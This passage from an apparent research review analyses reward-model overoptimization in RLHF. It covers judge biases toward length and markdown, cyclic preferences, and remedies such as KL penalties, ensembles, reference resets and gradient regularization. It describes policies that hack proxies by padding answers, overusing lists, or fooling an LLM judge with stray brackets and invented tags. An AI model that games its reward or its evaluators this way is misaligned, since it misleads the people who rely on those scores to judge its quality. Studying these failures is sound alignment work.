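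Random errors pull every win rate towards 50%. If a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs regardless of which policy wrote the better answer, a true win rate of 70% appears as 62%. Such errors make harm look smaller, but they can't turn an average loss into a win. Systematic errors can do that, and a policy may learn to exploit them.

Length is the best-known example. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The table's middle column is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The last column converts this to a win rate, counting ties as half.

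| Judge | Preference for length | Win rate from padding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, a policy that had learned only to pad its answers could beat its starting policy 70% of the time. Formatting had an even larger effect on four of the five judges. In a sample of answer pairs with the same content, these judges chose markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain text 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

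Norman and colleagues seem to contradict the result on length. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was never above 0.011, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.0025. But they used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many ways besides length, while Soumik's pairs isolate padding. Soumik's test is more relevant to overoptimization because training can push a policy towards padding that ordinary answers rarely contain.

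One remedy is a length-controlled win rate, which fits a regression to the judge's preferences and then removes the part that depends on length (*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, 2026). *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, had a rank correlation of 81% with a human ranking before this correction and 95% after it. The human ranking was also controlled for style, so part of the improvement may come from making similar corrections to both rankings.

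Removing the effect of length can also remove real quality, since a longer summary may cover more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, people's preference for their models trained on human feedback fell by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model still beat the human summaries about 65% of the time. Reporting both the raw and the length-controlled win rate is better than treating either as the true rate.

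### Cyclic preferences

A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. Xu and colleagues found cycles on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and on 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models being compared were about equally good, as neighbouring checkpoints of one run often are.

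In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) found that only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed cycles when four AI judges assessed coherence. But 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality assessed. The second range makes cycles seem more common than they are, because each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples. Even if only 1% of triples formed cycles, many documents would have one.

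Most cycles disappear when the experimenter averages over prompts. Xu and colleagues found none between whole models when they showed each pair in both orders. But the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model was the common opponent.

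*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern for the automated judge JEV, with only 639 of 82,160 triples being cyclic. A stricter condition requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C is at least as high as both of those win rates. Only 80% of the triples tested for this condition met it. JEV was thus more reliable about which answer was better than about how much better. It was also least stable on close calls. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 11% of pairs when JEV gave its choice a probability of 50% to 70%, and in none when the probability was above 95%.

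These inconsistencies make it risky to infer harm by comparing two policies' win rates against the same human answers. If the starting policy wins 45% of the time and the final policy wins 42%, the 3-point difference is smaller than the 4-point inconsistency in the GPT-4 Turbo example. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing models directly when there are three or fewer. An overoptimization run has three policies of interest (the start, the peak and the end), so it needs only three direct comparisons, plus a separate set of prompts for choosing the peak.

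## How conclusions about causes and remedies change with the measure

A remedy for reward hacking can lead to a better final model in several ways. Final gold reward is the peak minus the drop, so for two runs on the same gold scale

improvement in final gold reward = rise in the peak + reduction in the drop

The drop in gold reward can shrink because the reward falls more slowly, because the peak comes later, or because the run stops sooner. Stopping sooner requires no new method, while a higher peak means that the optimizer got more real quality out of training. A paper that reports only final scores doesn't distinguish a higher peak from an earlier stop.

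### A KL penalty stops the run sooner

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using KL penalties of several strengths. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. They call this "KL penalty ineffectiveness", and they left the penalty out of their other experiments because it also widened the proxy-gold gap.

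The penalty did not raise the peak, but it can still limit the final drop. Suppose gold reward peaks at 25 nats and a run without a penalty ends at 100 nats. By the fitted formula for reinforcement learning, the final policy keeps 61% of its peak gain. If a penalty halts the policy at 37.5 nats, it keeps 98%. If a stronger penalty halts it at 6.25 nats, it reaches 85% of the peak gain and has no drop. The stronger penalty therefore looks better than the weaker one when measured by drop but worse when measured by regret, as early stopping did in the small environments.

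The gap also depends on where one compares the runs. Suppose the peak gain is 1 and proxy reward grows by 0.30 per unit of distance (the square root of KL divergence) without a penalty and by 0.35 with one. At 37.5 nats, where the run with the penalty ends, the gap is 0.86 without the penalty and 1.17 with it. The run without the penalty continues to 100 nats, where its gap is 2.39. The penalty therefore widens the gap at equal KL divergence, even though the final gap is about half as large with it.

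Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, already limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the initial policy. They don't know why this limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty does.

Later results fit the early-stopping reading fairly well. With a single proxy and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly lowered the final gold reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics (GSM8K). When a program checked the answers, a KL penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's final accuracy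 from 52.1% to 44.2% and barely changed that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When a fallible language-model judge scored the answers instead, the penalty raised the larger model's final accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. Holding a policy back can prevent a collapse when the proxy is bad, though it lowers performance slightly or moderately when the proxy is good.

### A larger policy gains less but ends higher

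Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward but gained less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, so Gao and colleagues concluded that larger policies do not overoptimize more. The pattern was similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters.

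This conclusion depends on the measure. The invented numbers below follow the same pattern, with a best policy that scores 2.0.

| | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start, peak and end | 0, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 1.2, 1.0 |
| Gain from start to end | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Regret | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Drop from peak | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Growth in the gap | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of proxy gain with no matching gold gain | 50% | 62% |

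The larger policy is better by regret and worse by gain, and the two policies tie on drop and on growth in the gap. By the last row, which corresponds to the "rent" measure described earlier, the larger policy appears to exploit the proxy more. Whenever two policies have the same growth in the gap, the one with the smaller gold gain will appear to exploit the proxy more, because the same error makes up a larger share of its smaller proxy gain.

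The comparison also depends on the stopping point. The 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far after the same number of training steps, so comparing the policies at equal steps would measure it at an earlier stage of overoptimization. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look much more alike at equal proxy reward. A reader who instead compared them at 10 nats of KL divergence might find best-of-n past its peak and reinforcement learning still climbing, and conclude that reinforcement learning resists reward hacking better.

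In best-of-n, KL divergence grows roughly with log n, because the method searches close to the starting policy. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the result of the last. Some of this divergence has nothing to do with reward. A policy that learned to swap synonyms at random could diverge by many nats without changing either score. A targeted change that adds little KL divergence could still alter the policy's behaviour a great deal.

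Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak, and the height of the peak doesn't depend on the horizontal axis. For a finished run, the size of the drop doesn't depend on the axis either, but it does depend on when the experimenter stopped the run. A fair comparison of drops therefore requires a common stopping rule, such as stopping each run at the same proxy reward or after the same amount of compute.

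Even two reinforcement learning plots can have different axes. Coste and colleagues estimate KL divergence as half the average squared log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which is accurate only while the policies are close. If one applies their formula to whole answers, as they write it, an estimate of 150 means the true KL divergence is at most √300, or about 17 nats.

### Two verdicts on reward-model ensembles

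An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then tried three ways of combining their scores. Mean optimization averages the scores, worst-case optimization takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average minus a multiple of the scores' variance. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, and with 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

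Coste and colleagues concluded that the two cautious ensemble methods, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted, "practically" eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n. With correct labels, ensembles ended about 30% above the average single proxy in gold reward. They must mostly have done so by raising the whole gold-reward curve, not by reducing the drop, because overoptimization was hard to observe in best-of-n without label noise. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the improvement was about 75%. Single proxies did overoptimize in that setting, so this figure combines a higher curve with a smaller drop.

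The win rates look more modest. In the runs with noisy labels, the ensembles' final best-of-n answers beat the single proxies' answers about 58% of the time. The average may have improved mainly because of a minority of prompts where a single proxy chose a very bad answer, or the 75% may be a large share of a small gain. With the largest proxies (1.3 billion parameters), the win rate rose to 72–74%.

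In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles reduced the drop in gold reward, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). Gold reward then stayed near its best level for 10,000 steps. This may be partly because the penalty stopped the policy from moving, but a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, so the ensembles did more than stop the run sooner. Disagreement within the ensemble also supports this conclusion. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training when the policy optimized their average, but only by about 20% when it optimized the uncertainty-weighted score.

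Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less favourable to ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*, concluding that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. They trained reward models on human preference data in three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). For each size, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times. A "finetune ensemble" combines five models that share their pretraining, as in Coste and colleagues' design, while a "pretrain ensemble" combines five with different pretraining. They used a larger reward model as the evaluator.

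They trained a separate policy to near convergence for each strength of KL penalty, instead of following one run over time. The peak below is therefore the best score at any penalty strength, and the end is the score at the weakest penalty they tried. The results are for a chat assistant and use ensembles that average their members' scores.

| Proxy size | Proxy | Peak | End | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
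| 220 million | Single | 1.43 | −0.35 | 1.78 |
| | Finetune ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 | 1.46 |
| | Pretrain ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 | 0.53 |
| 770 million | Single | 1.83 | 1.51 | 0.32 |
| | Finetune ensemble | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| | Pretrain ensemble | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 3 billion | Single | 2.32 | 2.25 | 0.08 |
| | Finetune ensemble | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0 |
| | Pretrain ensemble | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0 |

Pretrain ensembles helped at every proxy size, but in different ways. With the smallest proxies, replacing a single proxy with a pretrain ensemble raised the final score by 1.57, and 80% of this came from a smaller drop. The best score also came at a weaker penalty, so the ensemble delayed the peak. With the largest proxies, the final score rose by 0.41, and 81% of this came from a higher peak. Someone who measured only the drop would conclude that ensembles hardly matter for large reward models.

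Ensembles can raise gold reward even when there is no drop to prevent, because averaging reduces independent noise. In the earlier example with 100 answers and as much noise as signal, averaging five proxies raises the selected answer's gold reward from 1.77 to 2.29. If half of the error variance is common to all five, gold reward reaches only 1.98. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the optimal policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

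Shared pretraining appears to be one source of shared error among reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues used single 3-billion-parameter proxies to pick the best of 64 summaries. An average unselected summary scored 0.67 under every reward model. The selected summaries scored 2.88 under the proxies that picked them, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. With a gold model that shared the proxy's pretraining, the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score would have been 0.25 instead of 0.53. In reinforcement learning, evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data showed more reward hacking than the main evaluation did.

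Counting suspicious features gives the least favourable picture. About half of the assistant's answers were lists after training with the 770-million-parameter pretrain ensemble or with any of three of its five members, compared with 8% in the human preference data. At the penalty strength used for this count, the ensemble's gold reward was 2.10 and still rising as the penalty weakened, so there was no drop even though the ensemble did nothing to prevent the list habit. A list isn't always a worse answer, but the evaluator learned from the same preference data and may have overrated lists too.

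The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. Both found higher final rewards and smaller drops. Coste and colleagues say the drop disappeared under best-of-n, and under reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty, which is consistent with the zeros in the table. Eisenstein and colleagues also count drops that remained with small proxies, a fall in the other evaluator's win rate, and habits shared by every member of an ensemble.

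Neither comparison fully settles whether training did harm, because Eisenstein and colleagues do not tabulate the starting policy's score from the main evaluator. On a summarization task with the smallest proxies, the policy trained against a single proxy scored −1.78 at the weakest penalty and −0.97 at the strongest, where it had moved least from its start. If the starting policy scored close to −0.97, training at the weakest penalty lowered the score by about 0.8. But the policy trained at the strongest penalty had probably improved somewhat on its start, so the harm could be smaller.

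### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues study two remedies that change how the policy trains without changing the proxy. Reference resets, which come from earlier work, keep the KL penalty but replace its reference with the current policy every few hundred steps. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets rather than over the whole run.

They tested resets on summarization, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. The table shows win rates against the dataset's own summaries.

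| Policy | Start | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Because the table includes the starting policies, it shows that neither method did harm by this measure. Resets ended higher for three of the four policies, but the table can't show whether they raised the peak or reduced the fall.

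Resets may help simply because they allow more optimization. In theory, the best policy after k stages with penalty strength β is the same as the best policy after a single stage with strength β/k, because each stage multiplies an answer's probability by e^(reward/β), and k stages multiply it by e^(k × reward/β). If this were the whole explanation, weakening an ordinary penalty would work equally well.

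Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of weaker penalties, and none matched the resets. Gradually weakening the penalty helped, but less than the resets did. They also compared a run with resets to one with a correspondingly weaker fixed penalty, at a point where both had similar proxy rewards. The run with resets had a much higher gold reward. The resets therefore led to a different policy, with a smaller gap between proxy and gold reward at the same proxy reward, rather than to an earlier or later point on the same curve.

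### Gradient regularization

The second remedy, gradient regularization, steers training away from sharp peaks in proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues reason that when nearly identical answers get very different scores, the proxy is probably wrong about at least one of them. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the squared length of the gradient, the vector pointing in the direction of the fastest increase in proxy reward. At each step, the method calculates the gradient, moves the model slightly along it, and calculates it again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to adjust the model to reach a flatter region.

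Their proof assumes that answers vary continuously and that true reward changes smoothly between similar answers. Text doesn't fit these assumptions well, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. They also acknowledge that the method could favour a broad, flat region where the proxy is consistently wrong.

In mathematics experiments with a rule-based reward, they recorded accuracy at the start and at four later points for five groups of questions, divided by how often the starting model could solve that category of question. The table shows each group's highest and final accuracy, in percent.

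| Starting model's accuracy by category | Start | No regularization, peak / end | Gradient regularization, peak / end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 11.7 | 15.2 / 14.3 | 16.2 / 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 31.9 | 39.0 / 37.6 | 41.8 / 41.8 |
| 40–60% | 49.1 | 58.3 / 56.2 | 59.4 / 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 68.0 | 76.2 / 73.9 | 76.7 / 76.5 |
| Over 80% | 83.0 | 88.0 / 87.9 | 89.6 / 89.2 |

With the five groups weighted equally at each step, the unregularized run peaked at 55.1% and ended at 54.0%, while the regularized run peaked at 56.6% and ended at 56.5%. Of the 2.5-point final improvement, 1.5 points came from a higher peak and about 1.0 point from a smaller drop afterward. The regularized run also used a higher learning rate, so the method may not account for all of the improvement.

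Ackermann and colleagues describe the unregularized run as hacking even a rule-based reward by concentrating on easy questions at the expense of hard ones. The run shows no harm, since every group ended above its starting accuracy. Every group except the easiest does show a drop, and the largest was in the 60–80% group, which is fairly easy. Some of these drops may be noise. If a group had 1,000 questions, accuracy near 15% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is larger than the hardest group's drop of 0.9 points.

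Ackermann and colleagues' results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, can show only part of the effect because the researchers stopped each run early, using the win rate during training. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers under gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with no regularization. These scores are near the peak, so they are evidence of a higher peak but do not measure the fall that early stopping prevented.

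For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the whole process was repeated three times, including training the reward model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every repeat, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points, but win rates with the KL penalty alone ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. Comparing methods across different repeats could therefore easily give the wrong ranking. Resets beat gradient regularization in the repeat with the most accurate reward model and lost in the other two.

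### Retraining the reward model

The remedies so far use preference data the developer already has, whereas retraining adds new data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, plotted gold reward against KL divergence over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and a new proxy learned from the labels. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most settings had eight random seeds.

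Each round of retraining reduced overoptimization and raised gold reward, but most methods gained little after the third round, and a small drop in gold reward remained after the fourth. The slowing gains roughly match Gao and colleagues' prediction that the benefit of k rounds grows with log k, so that the second round adds 0.69 units and the fourth adds 0.29.

Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked best by a wide margin, but it also gave the fourth proxy four times as many comparisons as the first. Training a single proxy on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would separate the effect of more data from the effect of fresh data. The amount of data could matter a lot, since Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

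Wolf and colleagues also varied where each round began. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from the latest policy often failed to undo earlier overoptimization. This seems to conflict with the success of reference resets, which also continue from the latest policy. The results probably differ because Wolf and colleagues used a much weaker penalty, 0.0001 compared with 0.2 to 0.4 in most of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with resets. The reward scales differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a nearly unpenalized policy can drift a long way before training switches to the next proxy.

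The averaging in their plots may also affect the apparent drop. Wolf and colleagues pooled the seeds, grouped the measurements by KL divergence, and averaged the gold reward in each group. Only the seeds that drifted furthest contribute to the averages at the highest KL divergences. If those seeds also had the lowest gold reward, the average curve would fall there even if no individual run declined.

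### The findings side by side

The table compares each result with the alternative in its own paper. "Lower regret" means higher gold reward, measured against the same best policy. "Plot" means readers would have to take the measure from a curve, and a dash means the comparison lacks the necessary data.

| Finding | Regret | Drop from peak | Harm | Proxy-gold gap | Win rate or exploit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
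| KL penalty (Gao and colleagues) | Lower if it stops near the peak, higher if well before | Same or smaller | Same or smaller | Wider at equal KL divergence | – |
| Larger policy (Gao and colleagues) | Lower | Plot | Plot | About equal | – |
| Reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n (Gao and colleagues) | Lower at the peak | Depends on the stopping rule | Plot | Wider at first | – |
| Cautious ensembles (Coste and colleagues) | Lower | Smaller or none | Plot | Plot | Usually beat single proxies |
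| Pretrain ensembles (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Lower | Smaller or none | Start not tabulated | – | Higher win rate, same habits |
| Reference resets (Ackermann and colleagues) | Lower for three of four policies | – | None | Narrower at similar proxy reward | Higher win rate for three of four |
| Gradient regularization, mathematics (Ackermann and colleagues) | Lower | Smaller | None with or without it | – | – |
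| Repeated retraining (Wolf and colleagues) | Lower | Smaller, not zero | Plot | Probably narrower | – |

Most of the remedies look good when measured by either regret or drop. The disagreements are mainly in the last two columns, where a KL penalty widens the gap and ensembles leave habits such as list-writing in place. Harm is the hardest column to fill in, although it requires only the scores of the starting and final policies.

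### The smallest useful set of numbers

An experimenter could let readers calculate nearly all of these measures by reporting six things:

- **Start:** the starting policy's gold and proxy rewards.
- **Peak:** both rewards at the best checkpoint, chosen on one set of prompts and measured on another.
- **End:** both rewards for the final policy, on the same prompts as the peak.
- **Ceiling:** the best gold reward that any method has reached with the same data and optimization budget.
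- **Differences by prompt:** how much gold reward changed from start to end on each prompt.
- **Uncertainty:** the error from sampling answers and the variation between repeated training runs.

Researchers can calculate harm and the drop from the gold reward at the start, peak and end. If they also have proxy rewards on the same scale, they can calculate the gap. They can estimate avoidable regret by subtracting the end reward from the ceiling. From the differences on each prompt, they can find harm that isn't visible in the average, as well as the win rate against the starting policy if the judge prefers answers with higher gold reward. Someone still has to inspect the answers to measure an exploit rate, and calculating total regret requires the best policy's score.

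Aouad and colleagues came close to this for best-of-n. They measured gains over the starting policy on 128 prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, and plotted full curves for some of their proxies. But their main results use only the peak, which they chose and measured on the same prompts, so a reader can't calculate the drop from those results.

Ackermann and colleagues' school mathematics results make a good test because accuracy has a maximum of 100% and they trained the same models with both a fallible judge and a program that checks answers. The best accuracy with the program, 56.2% for the smaller model and 75.7% for the larger one, can serve as an estimate of each model's ceiling. The table applies the list to the runs with the judge, in percentage points.

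| Model and training | Start | End | Harm | Ceiling − end | Questions that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, no regularization | 3.0 | 20.7 | 0 | 35.5 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 0.5 billion, KL penalty | 3.0 | 24.2 | 0 | 32.0 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 0.5 billion, gradient regularization | 3.0 | 41.0 | 0 | 15.2 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 1.5 billion, no regularization | 37.5 | 1.9 | 35.6 | 73.8 | 35.6 to 37.5 |
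| 1.5 billion, KL penalty | 37.5 | 55.5 | 0 | 20.2 | 0 to 37.5 |
| 1.5 billion, gradient regularization | 37.5 | 67.8 | 0 | 7.9 | 0 to 32.2 |

The ranges in the last column are the narrowest that can be calculated from the averages. With the KL penalty, the larger model might still solve every question it could solve before, or it might now fail all of those and solve others instead. The differences on each prompt would show what happened.

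The peak accuracies are not given as numbers, but the averages still provide lower bounds on the drops. The larger unregularized model started at 37.5%, so its accuracy dropped at least 35.6 points from its peak. Ackermann and colleagues report that the smaller model's accuracy peaked early, then fell as the model learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented tags. That run had a drop but no harm, because the model started at only 3.0%. The gap between the judge's scores and the accuracy can't be calculated because they are on different scales.

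The smaller model's results average three training runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.8 points, so gradient regularization clearly does better than the KL penalty there. The larger model had only one run per setting. Ackermann and colleagues also didn't tune the strength of either method for these tasks, so a better-chosen KL penalty might narrow the difference.

The starting score of 3.0% is the most questionable figure. Training with the program raised it to more than 50%, which suggests that the model could already solve many of the questions but didn't give its answers in the required format. If a more lenient check had put the starting accuracy at 30% and left the final accuracy at 20.7%, the unregularized run would have caused 9.3 points of harm instead of none.
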